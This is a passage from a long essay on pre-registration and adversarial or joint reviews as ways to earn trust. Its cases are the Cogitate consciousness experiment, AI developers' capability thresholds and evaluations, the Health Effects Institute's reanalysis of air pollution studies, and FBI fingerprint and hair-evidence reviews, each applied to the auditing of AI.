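Neither camp abandoned its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results corroborated their overall claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony partly to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also complained that the analysis had departed from the registered plan by including electrodes that were active only briefly. Ferrante and colleagues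 had disclosed this change and reported similar results when they restricted the analysis to active electrodes. Because the plan had been registered, the two sides could at least argue about a specific departure from it.

Workspace supporters replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, pointing out that the prefrontal cortex had ignited when pictures appeared, even when the pictures were irrelevant to the task. They also objected that the experiment could not test their most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every picture was clearly visible. They describe the experiment's limits fairly, but they knew about those limits when they agreed to the experiment.

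The predictions were also less opposed than they looked. In an earlier, similar experiment, reported in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023) found lasting activity at the back of the brain and a brief response at the front, again with no burst at the end. They argued that the two theories' predictions about timing were "in fact, not adversarial", because both patterns can occur in the same brain and may reflect different parts of an experience.

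Cogitate's organisers presented early results in June 2023, and that September a public letter called integrated information theory pseudoscience. According to Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The CBC theory and its entailments*, 124 scholars signed the letter, including Bernard Baars, who first proposed the idea of a global workspace. They objected to press coverage that presented the theory as a leading one that had survived a test, and said the experiment had little to do with the theory's core claims. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) later examined the pseudoscience charge critically and looked for lessons in the dispute. The New York Times (2025) reported that the study had become caught up in the kind of conflict its organisers wanted to avoid.

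The signatories had a point about the core claims. Ferrante and colleagues tested where and when the theories' supporters expected to see brain activity, because the underlying mathematics is hard to test directly. They acknowledged that either camp could respond to a failure by revising the brain areas and keeping the mathematics. But this is also true of workspace theory, and a theory isn't pseudoscience just because it is hard to test directly. It may matter more for credibility that a few leading theorists had agreed to the predictions and could not easily disown the test, though their agreement did not bind the rest of the field.

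### A prediction needs a way to fail

Registering a prediction in advance limits later reinterpretation only if supporters of the theory also state what result would count against it. Suppose a reader gives a theory a 50% chance of being true and thinks a certain signal would appear 30% of the time if the theory were false. If supporters firmly predict the signal, so that it should appear 95% of the time if the theory is true, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.70, or 0.07, and the reader's belief in the theory falls to 7%. If they say only that the signal will "possibly" appear, and the reader takes this to mean 60%, the ratio is 0.40/0.70, or 0.57, and belief falls only to 36%.

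Something like this happened with the missing burst. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) says in some places that workspace theory predicts one burst when a picture appears and another when it disappears. Elsewhere it says the second burst would "possibly" occur, or would occur if the person consciously noticed the picture disappearing. The registered criteria still counted the absence of the second burst as a challenge to the theory.

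Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) then set out a follow-up in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They state that a burst of activity when the stimulus ends is "not a direct prediction" of workspace theory, since it depends on the subject being aware that the stimulus has ended. The theory can now pass the timing test without one. They also write that the theory predicts active, sustained maintenance of information in the workspace, whereas Melloni and colleagues had said that activity there could stop while an experience continued.

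The condition about awareness was already in the 2023 protocol, so workspace supporters did not invent it after seeing the results. But Ferrante and colleagues thought that the switch to a blank screen obviously changed what people experienced, and that the workspace should have registered it. The earlier plan could have prevented much of this dispute by checking whether participants noticed the picture disappear and specifying what a missing burst would mean if they did.

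The plan also lacked a rule for combining results from different analyses and recording methods into an overall verdict, although the organisers had given some predictions more weight than others. Ferrante and colleagues therefore declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. This avoided overclaiming, but it left each camp free to emphasise the results it liked.

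### Pre-registered tests of AI

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a pre-registered AI safety evaluation and describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in the field. The study examined whether a model's measured safety changes with its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it work in steps or use tools. The researchers decided in advance to treat two setups as equivalent only if the evidence placed the difference between them within 2 percentage points. They removed traces of the scaffold from the answers before scoring them and reported departures from their plan.

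They also listed 29 kinds of choice an analyst could make, and found that the scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent effect on safety. Someone who wanted a model to look safe, or dangerous, could therefore get that result without falsifying anything, which is a strong reason to fix the scoring method in advance.

A margin for equivalence also prevents the common mistake of treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety when the study was too small to find one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends such margins for studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, along with samples large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. It also recommends lenient corrections for testing many hypotheses at once, on the grounds that missing a catastrophic risk is worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for safety, but it would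 give readers who already suspect alarmism another argument. Reporting corrected and uncorrected results together, as the paper advises, would partly answer that argument.

Plans for weapons-related tests may be too dangerous to publish, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that government AI safety institutes keep them in a secure registry with restricted access, and that independent reviewers check the methods before data collection begins. Outsiders would have to trust the institute, but they could at least learn that a plan existed and whether the testers followed it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting on AI evaluations, covers whether a test's developers publicly registered its design, including their criteria for choosing and excluding tasks, before building it.

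### Capability thresholds as advance commitments

AI companies' closest equivalent to pre-registration is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks with such thresholds in 2023 and 2024. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

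A published threshold makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a model's results, that an ability it once called dangerous is acceptable. But the threshold is usually described in words, and the company chooses the tests, decides what the scores mean and can rewrite the framework. A clinical trial plan would be much less convincing if the drug's manufacturer could do all this.

The commitment has sometimes led to caution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out.

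Six months later, Anthropic handled a similar problem differently. Another of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores in advance below which it would rule this out, and Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached them. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 18 staff members who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do the job. Anthropic explained that the benchmarks were only early proxies for the threshold, and a model can indeed do well on short tasks without being able to replace an employee. But a suspicious reader will notice that Anthropic switched from a fixed passing mark to the opinions of its own staff just when the model reached the mark.

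In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework, which had originally covered it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024, but a medium rating had not blocked a release, so it did not need the change to keep selling the model. The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced this publicly and judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

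The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It argued that a company that paused alone would leave less careful developers to set the pace. It also said that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, because models came close to them without clearly crossing them. Nor, it said, had the thresholds created the consensus about risk it had hoped for. It replaced the commitment with a promise to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

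These reasons may all be sincere, and keeping a test that no longer measures the danger would make an assessment less accurate. But a reader who distrusts the company cannot tell whether it is correcting a bad test or escaping an inconvenient one. Developers could make this easier to judge by publishing, with each test, which harder test will replace it once a model reaches the top score, who will run that test, and whether the stricter safeguards will apply in the meantime.

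## A contested air pollution study reanalysed with money from both sides

Publishing a plan in advance does not help a reader who distrusts the data. In the 1990s, two American studies linked air pollution to early death using health records that the researchers had promised to keep confidential. The US government used the results to justify expensive regulations, and critics in industry and Congress wanted to see the data. The researchers instead opened their records to outside analysts chosen by the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation funded by both the government and vehicle makers.

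### Two studies and a costly rule

Douglas Dockery and colleagues published the Harvard Six Cities study in 1993. They had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, was 26% higher than in the least polluted, Portage in Wisconsin, after allowing for smoking and other differences. They emphasised one pollutant, fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and come largely from burning fuel.

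In 1995 Arden Pope and colleagues reported a similar result from a much larger group, 552,138 adults whom American Cancer Society volunteers had recruited for other research. Across the 50 cities with fine particle measurements, the death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The two studies' percentages cover different ranges of pollution. For each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, the death rate was about 13% higher in the Six Cities study and 7% higher in the Cancer Society study.

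In 1997, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these studies to set new limits on fine particles. It expected the limits to cost billions of dollars a year. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), critics suspected confounding, meaning that some other factor, such as smoking or lack of exercise, was more common in polluted cities and explained the extra deaths. They also argued that a few years of pollution measurements could not represent decades of exposure.

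Some critics insisted that data gathered with federal money should be public. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and removing names would not have kept that promise, because a date of death, an age and a city can identify someone in public death records.

### An institute with two paymasters

The Health Effects Institute dates from 1980, and its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. The EPA typically provides half of its core funding, and vehicle and engine companies (28 of them in 2000) provide the other half.

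Neither funder controls the findings. An independent board governs the institute, a Research Committee selects and oversees studies, and a separate Review Committee evaluates the results and publishes a commentary with them. The institute publishes its studies whichever funder the results favour. The EPA's *Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study*, a grant page for a later project, states that the agency awards the institute's overall grant but does not fund or establish the projects under that grant.

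AI assessments face two suspicions, that regulators exaggerate danger and that industry hides it. Joint funding by a regulator and industry addresses both, because readers can see that each side pays. Each funder also has a reason to complain if the institute favours the other. But the EPA was defending its own rule in this dispute, and vehicle makers were not the only companies with something to lose. Coal-fired power plants also produce fine particles, and their owners were not among the institute's regular sponsors.

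### Choosing the analysts

In January 1997 the EPA wrote to the researchers, encouraging them to let other scientists examine their work. In April Harvard asked the institute to organise a reanalysis, and the Cancer Society later did the same. Both agreed to the reanalysis before they knew who would do it or how extensive it would be.

The institute's board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the project. The board rejected anyone affiliated with the original studies but did not automatically exclude people with public opinions about the new limits. One member of the panel, the epidemiologist Suresh Moolgavkar, had been criticising the evidence in print since 1994. A separate advisory board included people from Mobil, General Motors, the United Auto Workers, the American Lung Association and the EPA. These advisers commented on the plan and the early analyses but did not run the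 analyses themselves.

Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel considered whether applicants had done research to support one side of the regulatory debate, had close ties to the original researchers, or had helped write the EPA's scientific review. It chose a mostly Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team presented its plan for public comment in April 1998, so critics could object to the methods before they knew the results.

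### Access without publication

The institute, the expert panel, the original researchers and Krewski's team signed an agreement in March 1998 under which the original researchers kept ownership of their data. Krewski's team could analyse the data only in a dedicated secure computing facility, and had to return or destroy its copies at the end. Reviewers could see the team's new data if they signed confidentiality agreements, but nobody else could see the original records without the researchers' written consent. The institute promised to publish all the methods and results.

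The original researchers answered questions and supplied documents, but took no part in the reanalysis. They could disagree in comments published alongside the final report, but could not block it.

### Checking the records

A specialist audit team first compared the computer files with the original documents. For each study, it drew random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates. In the Six Cities sample, one questionnaire and two certificates were missing, and the rest had few errors. The auditors also found a programming mistake that had cut short the follow-up of some participants, losing about 1% of the total observation time. The cleaner cities of Portage and Topeka lost the most. Correcting the mistake generally increased the estimated risk from pollution.

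The pollution records were in worse condition. The original Six Cities database no longer existed, so the auditors had to use a reconstruction. The researchers had also applied different rules for discarding measurements in different years, and one rule had removed more than half of the affected readings from Topeka.

The Cancer Society had destroyed its paper questionnaires after microfilming them and lost its follow-up records when it moved from New York to Atlanta. Programming errors had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women, almost a tenth of the deaths that should have been counted. The society had noticed the errors before the audit. Including the missing women slightly strengthened the link with pollution.

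Krewski's team had no raw pollution measurements to audit for the Cancer Society study, so it built its own dataset from EPA databases and got essentially the same results.

### Repeating the calculations

The team next repeated the original analyses. A risk ratio of 1.26 means that the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted, after adjustment for other differences. The ratios were:

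| | Six Cities | Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in fine particles between most and least polluted cities (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Original risk ratio | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Reanalysed risk ratio | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Reanalysed, with many more personal characteristics | 1.27 | 1.17 |

The matching results made fraud or a serious calculation error much less likely, but they could not rule out confounding, because a second team can reproduce a misleading analysis exactly. Most of the project therefore went into testing other explanations for the findings.

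### Testing other explanations

Krewski's team added more detail on smoking, along with marital status, alcohol and other personal characteristics. It also created an index of how dirty each participant's job was, in case people in polluted cities were dying from exposures at work. None of this changed the estimates for deaths from all causes much. But more than 15% of the Cancer Society's job records contained coding errors, so the team could not completely rule out an effect of occupation.

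Pollution had a larger estimated effect on people who had not finished high school. The Cancer Society's volunteers had recruited friends, relatives and neighbours, who were better educated than the general population, so the original researchers thought their study might have understated the national risk.

Other tests weakened the original findings. When the team let pollution in the Six Cities study vary over time instead of using a long-term average, the risk ratio fell from 1.31 to 1.16 but remained statistically significant. In the Cancer Society study, the team tested 20 characteristics of the cities, from income to water hardness. Only population change and sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, greatly reduced the link with fine particles.

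Neighbouring cities also tended to have similar pollution and death rates. Treating the cities as independent can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of particles, and in several analyses it was no longer statistically significant. The link between sulphur dioxide and death remained after the same adjustments.

This mattered for policy because a rule against fine particles might have partly targeted the wrong pollutant. But sulphur dioxide turns into sulphate particles in the air, so adjusting for the gas could also remove part of the particles' real effect. The institute's reviewers warned that the geographical adjustments might have overcorrected the results for fine particles, which spread over whole regions. They agreed with Krewski's team that more than one component of urban pollution could be responsible, and said that no single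 study of this kind could prove cause and effect.

### Who accepted the result

The original researchers called the reanalysis a substantial contribution and said it strengthened their conclusions, but complained that it sometimes seemed "an attempt to bludgeon the data until they succumbed". They had a good statistical argument, because someone who tries enough combinations of variables can make a real effect disappear by chance. The public plan made that harder, but the reanalysis team still had plenty of choices. The reanalysis cost about $1 million, and the researchers thought such exercises should be reserved for exceptional cases.

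In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the fine particle limits and rejected the argument that the EPA had to obtain and publish the raw data behind the studies it used. The institute now describes its reanalysis as a landmark, though it is not a neutral judge of its own work.

Moolgavkar helped oversee the project but was not persuaded. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, Laden and colleagues, 2012) reports that he was still questioning the statistical models and the evidence at low pollution levels in 2005 and 2007. The paper extended the Six Cities study to 2009 to try to answer such doubts, and found that each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles was associated with a 14% higher death rate. However, Dockery was a co-author, so this was not an independent check.

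Studies of other groups of people provided a better test of the original finding. *Particulate Matter Exposures, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Disease* found no link between fine particles and deaths from all causes among male health professionals in the Northeast and Midwest. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure* describes a much larger analysis of 81 million people aged 65 or older in Canada, the United States and Europe, which found a link in all three places. The case for the original finding now rests much more on this later research than on the reanalysis.

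### The fight over "secret science"

Political demand for the data continued despite the reanalysis. In 1998, while the reanalysis was under way, Congress passed the Shelby Amendment, named after the Republican senator Richard Shelby. The amendment required the White House budget office to make data from federally funded research available under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1999 the office interpreted this narrowly, protecting private medical information and limiting the requirement to published findings that an agency had used in making rules.

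In August 2013, thirteen years after the reanalysis, Republicans on the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for data from both studies. The House later passed several bills to stop the agency from relying on science whose data were not public, but none passed the Senate. Scott Pruitt, the EPA administrator under President Trump, proposed a similar rule in 2018. The final version, in January 2021, required the agency to give less weight to important studies if outsiders could not get the data needed to validate them, though the administrator could make exceptions.

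A federal judge in Montana struck down the rule on February 1, 2021, at the new Biden administration's request. The judge had found that the rule went beyond the EPA's power to make internal housekeeping rules, which the agency had used to adopt it. The court therefore never decided whether unpublished data should count for less.

Trump returned to the issue in May 2025 with an executive order on "gold standard science", which told agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific findings where the law allowed. The order put political appointees in charge of handling violations, so critics could suspect selective enforcement. In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the EPA declined to put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles, saying the estimates were too uncertain.

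The agency has also lost many of the people who could judge such evidence. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Trump Administration Attacks on Science* (2025), a report by the Democratic minority, records that the EPA dismissed every member of two scientific advisory boards in January 2025. Reilly's *EPA Research Cuts Stoke Fears Over Scientific Independence* (2025) reports that in July the EPA's administrator confirmed plans to dissolve the agency's research office, which had employed more than 1,500 people.

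The EPA has not stopped paying the Health Effects Institute, but it has changed what it pays for. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows these sources of income for years ending in June:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |

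The EPA's total contribution rose, but its grants for the institute's traditional work fell by almost half, for reasons not given in the accounts. An institute's main programme can therefore lose its balance between funders even if neither of them leaves.

### The case for open data

The critics had a reasonable case for publishing the data. People who have to pay for a regulation have an interest in checking its basis, but the institute gave access to only one team, which it had chosen. That team had to give up the data when it finished, so a sceptic with a new idea had no easy way to test it. The reanalysis also showed why access matters, because ordinary peer review had not caught the missing deaths or revealed how much the results depended on sulphur dioxide.

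But a rule that discounts confidential data also discounts many studies of human health, however good they are. It would tend to favour companies whose products cause harm, because evidence of that harm often comes from medical records. A better compromise is to let any qualified researcher, including known critics, apply for supervised access. Researchers can already apply to use records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, under strict privacy conditions. The analysis of 81 million people included those records.

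### Applying the method to AI

Some test questions are dangerous to publish, but AI developers also have other reasons for withholding data. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would let anyone copy it or remove its safeguards, and test logs can contain private conversations. Developers therefore redact parts of their risk reports, but outsiders could still check them under an arrangement modelled on the 1998 agreement. Critics could help choose the questions for an independent team, which would work on the developer's secure computers and publish everything except the dangerous details.

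The team should look for missing tests as well as mistakes in the reported ones. A random sample of 250 records has a 92% chance of catching an error that affects 1% of the file, but it cannot reveal records that someone left out. Krewski's team confirmed the 5,421 missing deaths by rebuilding the study group from the full list of 1.2 million people. An AI auditor could use computing logs in the same way to list every test the developer ran, then ask why some results did not appear in the report.

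AI auditors would have one advantage over Krewski's team, which could not remeasure Topeka's air from 1979. An auditor with access to a model can run a new test on it.

They would also have much less time. The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request to publication, but AI developers often replace their models within months. An institute would need to have its staff, contracts and secure facilities ready before a dispute began. Confidentiality is also harder to protect than it was with medical files, because analysts who learn how to make a weapon will still know how after they return the documents. Governments would probably require security clearances for the most dangerous tests, and some of the outspoken critics whose approval would be most valuable might not get them.

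Funding may be the hardest part to copy. Twenty-eight companies provided half of the Health Effects Institute's money, so the average company paid less than 2% of the institute's budget. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. If five of them provided half the money for a similar AI institute, each would pay 10% of the budget on average, and the institute would have more reason to fear upsetting any one of them. A compulsory fee would reduce that pressure, because a developer could not withdraw its money after a bad result.

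The government and AI developers may not be opponents the way the EPA and vehicle makers were. An administration that wants rapid AI development could share the companies' interest in a reassuring result, so joint funding would do little to persuade readers who worry about industry influence. Adding money from a foundation concerned about AI risk would help persuade them, but critics such as David Sacks would distrust that money. The institute would probably need money from all three, with none of them able to choose the analysts or stop publication.

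## Forensic science reviewed together with its critics

Like most people who give a second opinion, Krewski's team knew the original pollution results before checking them. That knowledge can make a reviewer too ready to agree. On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. An FBI computer compared the print with millions on file and listed 20 candidates. An examiner concluded that the fourth-ranked candidate, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. Another examiner confirmed the match, and the head of their unit agreed.

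All three were wrong, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI repeated that it was "absolutely confident", without having asked why the Spanish disagreed. It arrested Mayfield on May 6. A court-appointed fingerprint expert backed the FBI on May 19, the same day Spain identified the print as that of an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the government later paid him $2 million.

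### Why the second examiner should work blind

The two men's prints were unusually alike. Ten of the features that the FBI used to identify Mayfield also matched Daoud. But after finding these, the first examiner began taking details from Mayfield's clear print and reading them into the blurred one from Madrid. He explained away a large area that did not match by supposing that another finger had touched the bag there.

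A colleague who repeats the comparison should catch such mistakes, but the FBI's verifiers knew that another examiner had already declared a match. The unit chief told investigators that his respect for the two examiners had biased his review. He also said that he had not had to settle a single disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking over in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This could mean that the first examiners were extremely careful, or that verification was a weak check on their work.

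The Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure for this error. The verifier had retired, declined an interview and left no notes on his reasoning. The inspector general also gave weight to the fact that the court's expert made the same mistake, even though he had no reason to fear contradicting an FBI colleague. But the expert also knew the FBI's answer, because the court had appointed him to review it, and this weakens the evidence. The inspector general still recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded, and recommended requiring examiners to record the features they see in a crime scene print before looking at a suspect's.

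False matches can be much rarer when a second examiner works blind, without knowing the first one's conclusion. Suppose an examiner wrongly matches 1 in 100 pairs of prints from different people. If a second examiner works blind and independently makes mistakes at the same rate, both will be wrong about 1 pair in 10,000. If the second examiner instead defers to the first half the time, they will agree on a false match for about 1 pair in 200, 50 times as often. Real errors are not fully independent, since a print that misleads one expert is more likely to mislead another, and the print in the Mayfield case might have misled a blind examiner too.

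### Agreeing on the limits of hair comparison

The FBI later reviewed another of its methods, microscopic hair comparison, with some of its harshest critics. An examiner compares a hair from a crime scene with hairs from a suspect on more than 20 characteristics. The comparison can sometimes rule the suspect out. But nobody knew how many other people had hair that would look the same, so a similar hair could show only that the suspect was a possible source.

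FBI examiners often told juries much more than that. Between 2009 and 2012, DNA tests cleared three men in Washington, DC, whom juries had convicted partly on FBI hair evidence. *Hair Microscopy* (2018), from the Committee for Public Counsel Services, reports that in one of their cases the FBI had matched a dog's hair to the defendant.

In July 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). Contexts' *Microscopic Hair Comparison and the Sociology of Science* calls the four organizations "at least somewhat strange bedfellows", because the outside groups had often attacked the forensic science that the FBI and the department used in court.

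Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, pieced together how the review worked. That November, before scoring the transcripts, the four parties signed a statement on the limits of the science. It defined three types of error:

- The examiner said or implied that the hair came from one particular person and nobody else.
- The examiner gave a probability, or described a coincidental match as rare, when no valid statistics existed.
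- The examiner cited experience, such as thousands of past comparisons with hardly any coincidental matches, to suggest that the identification was reliable.

FBI scientists and lawyers then tested the definitions on 12 transcripts and wrote guidance for scoring the rest. They looked for convictions in which FBI hair evidence had incriminated someone before 2000 and nobody had tested the hair for DNA. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis* explains that the FBI scored each case and sent its results to the two outside groups, whose lawyers did their own review. The Champion's *First Convictions Vacated as a Result of the Hair Microscopy Review Project* (2016) adds that the parties had a procedure for trying to resolve disagreements. They also agreed to release no results until they had reviewed 200 convictions, so neither side could publicise a few favourable cases early.

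The outside lawyers knew the FBI's scores, the same weakness as in the Mayfield case, but they had much less reason to defer to the FBI. Defence lawyers would have wanted to find any errors the FBI had missed, while the FBI had an interest in admitting as few as possible. The FBI's findings against its own examiners therefore deserve more weight than the same findings from the Innocence Project alone.

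### What 257 out of 268 means

The parties announced interim results together in April 2015. The FBI had reviewed about 500 cases, including 268 trials in which its examiners had given incriminating testimony. The testimony contained at least one erroneous statement in 257 of those trials (96%). NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 examiners had made such errors in testimony or laboratory reports. By 2018, reviewers had found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts (93%).

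The review had not tested whether the hair matches themselves were correct, though many news reports took its finding to mean that they were nearly always wrong. An examiner could overstate the evidence for a correct match, or carefully describe a hair as "consistent with" the suspect's when it came from someone else. As Cole and colleagues point out, a 96% rate of erroneous testimony is compatible with any rate of false matches from 0% to 100%. Better evidence on false matches comes from a 2002 study by Max Houck and Bruce Budowle, who ran DNA tests on hairs that FBI examiners had already compared. In 9 of the 80 cases where the examiners had found an association, the DNA showed that the hairs came from different people.

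The review also has weaknesses that a suspicious reader could use against it. The reviewers depended on whichever transcripts they could find, and the parties never published a full account of their methods or even a list of the cases. Outsiders cannot learn how often the FBI and the defence lawyers disagreed, or rescore the testimony themselves. The result is credible mainly because opponents announced it together, and anyone who distrusted all four parties would have little other reason to believe it.

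In an overlooked finding, reviewers found errors in only 856 of 1,729 of the examiners' laboratory reports (50%), compared with 93% of trial transcripts. Cole and colleagues think the most likely explanation is pressure to win convictions at trial. Other possible explanations are that testimony is longer than a report and leaves more room for mistakes, or that the cases with transcripts differed from the rest. An AI company's technical report might similarly be more accurate than its executives' statements to Congress. A joint review could first settle which claims a test result supports, then check press releases and testimony against those claims.

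Even careful language may be misunderstood. Cole and colleagues examined cases in which courts had later cleared the defendant, and found that 61% of the state and local hair examiners' testimony had stayed within the agreed limits. They argue that such testimony did as much damage as exaggerated testimony. That claim goes too far, because a sample of wrongful convictions leaves out every trial in which cautious testimony led the jury to acquit. But the cases do show that an accurate caveat often failed to protect an innocent person. Readers of an AI risk assessment might likewise overlook the phrase "could not rule out" and remember only the danger.

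### What happened to the convictions

An earlier Justice Department review, which began in 1996 without the defence groups, shows the difference their involvement made. Hsu's *Convicted defendants left uninformed of forensic flaws found by Justice Dept* (2012) reported that officials had known of problems in some cases but never told the defendants. Texas executed Benjamin Boyle more than a year after the review began, although a prosecutor wrote in a memo that he would not have been eligible for the death penalty without the FBI's flawed work. The inspector general later found that the FBI had not given death penalty cases enough priority.

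Under the 2012 agreement, the Justice Department had to notify defendants or their lawyers. It also offered DNA testing and agreed to waive some procedural objections to appeals. But the Washington Post's *Federal review stalled after finding forensic errors by FBI lab unit* reported in 2014 that the FBI had stopped reviewing cases for almost a year after the early results turned out badly. At least 35 of the 268 trials had ended in a death sentence, and The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* reports errors in 33 of those. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison*, nine people whose convictions relied partly on improper hair evidence had already been executed, and five more had died in prison.

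George Perrot received notice in 2014 that an FBI examiner had given flawed testimony at his trial in Massachusetts. In January 2016 a judge granted him a new trial on the rape and burglary charges because the testimony had exceeded the limits of the science. It was the first such ruling in the country that did not also rest on DNA evidence pointing to innocence. Massachusetts fully exonerated him in 2017.

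Most of the 257 defendants have not been exonerated. Some were probably guilty, and other evidence may have been enough to convict them. But most no longer had a lawyer when they received their notices, and had no right to one at public expense. The Justice Department could waive objections only in federal cases, but FBI examiners had also testified in state courts across the country, and state prosecutors had not signed the agreement. The Marshall Project (2023) reported on a Florida case in which lawyers for a man named Murray say his murder conviction depended on flawed hair testimony. Prosecutors have argued that he already had his chance to challenge it.

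The FBI had also trained several hundred state and local examiners, and it urged states to hold their own reviews. *New Arizona task force works to right wrongful convictions through hair evidence* (ASU News, 2018) describes one in Arizona, on which defence lawyers, prosecutors and police worked together. By December 2023, Cole and colleagues could identify at most 17 states with some form of review, and none had published its results. The agreement's signatories had largely accepted its findings, but it did not commit anyone else to act on them.

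### Two expert reports that prosecutors resisted

The Justice Department reacted very differently to two reports by outside scientists. In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study forensic science, concluded that only DNA analysis had been shown to consistently link evidence to a particular person with a high degree of certainty. The committee wanted an independent federal agency to oversee the field, but Congress never created one. Some federal prosecutors told courts that the report was not meant to affect which evidence courts admitted, and cited remarks by Harry Edwards, the judge who had co-chaired the committee. Edwards publicly complained that the prosecutors had misrepresented him.

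In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers advising President Obama, went further, saying that when a method depends on human judgement, only tests of examiners' accuracy can show that it is valid. Fingerprint comparison met this standard, though with a higher error rate than many jurors would expect. Firearms comparison did not, because only one study had an appropriate design, and bite mark comparison was far from meeting it.

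Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the council's recommendations on what courts should admit. The FBI complained of unsupported assertions, and the National District Attorneys Association said the council had ignored a large body of research. In 2021 the department published a long rebuttal, arguing reasonably that the council had set aside other kinds of evidence about a method's reliability. But the department's prosecutors relied on these methods every day, so it was not a neutral judge. Records it later released include a question about why it opposed having experts tell juries when a method had no reliable error studies, but the department withheld its answer.

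The FBI probably accepted the hair review partly because it had helped to design it, and the department probably rejected the PCAST report partly because outsiders wrote it. However, the hair review was also much easier to accept. The FBI had begun adding DNA tests to hair comparisons in 1996, so admitting that old testimony was wrong did not threaten many current prosecutions, whereas PCAST's advice on firearms did. DNA had also proved some of the hair matches wrong, and firearms examiners faced no comparable test. A joint review of a method still in daily use would have been a harder test of whether participation wins acceptance.

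The closest thing to a joint review by forensic scientists and their critics was the National Commission on Forensic Science, which the Justice Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up in 2013. Its members included prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges, laboratory directors and independent scientists. Attorney General Jeff Sessions let it expire in April 2017 and moved its work to a group inside the department, which shows that a joint body is of limited use if one side can close it.

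No comparable national commission had replaced it by 2025. Courts have moved somewhat closer to the critics. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that an examiner should not have told a jury that bullets came from a particular gun. Since December 2023, the federal rules of evidence have explicitly required anyone calling an expert to show that the expert's opinion more likely than not reflects a reliable application of reliable methods. In 2025 a judicial committee proposed extending this standard to machine-generated evidence, including evidence from AI. The Justice Department's representative cast the only vote against seeking public comment on the proposal, and the comment period closed in February 2026.

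### Testing examiners as black boxes

PCAST wanted black-box studies, in which researchers give examiners samples whose true source is known and count their errors, whatever method the examiners use. The researchers don't have to settle whether the theory behind a method is sound. Similar tests can measure an AI system's behaviour even when nobody understands its internal workings.

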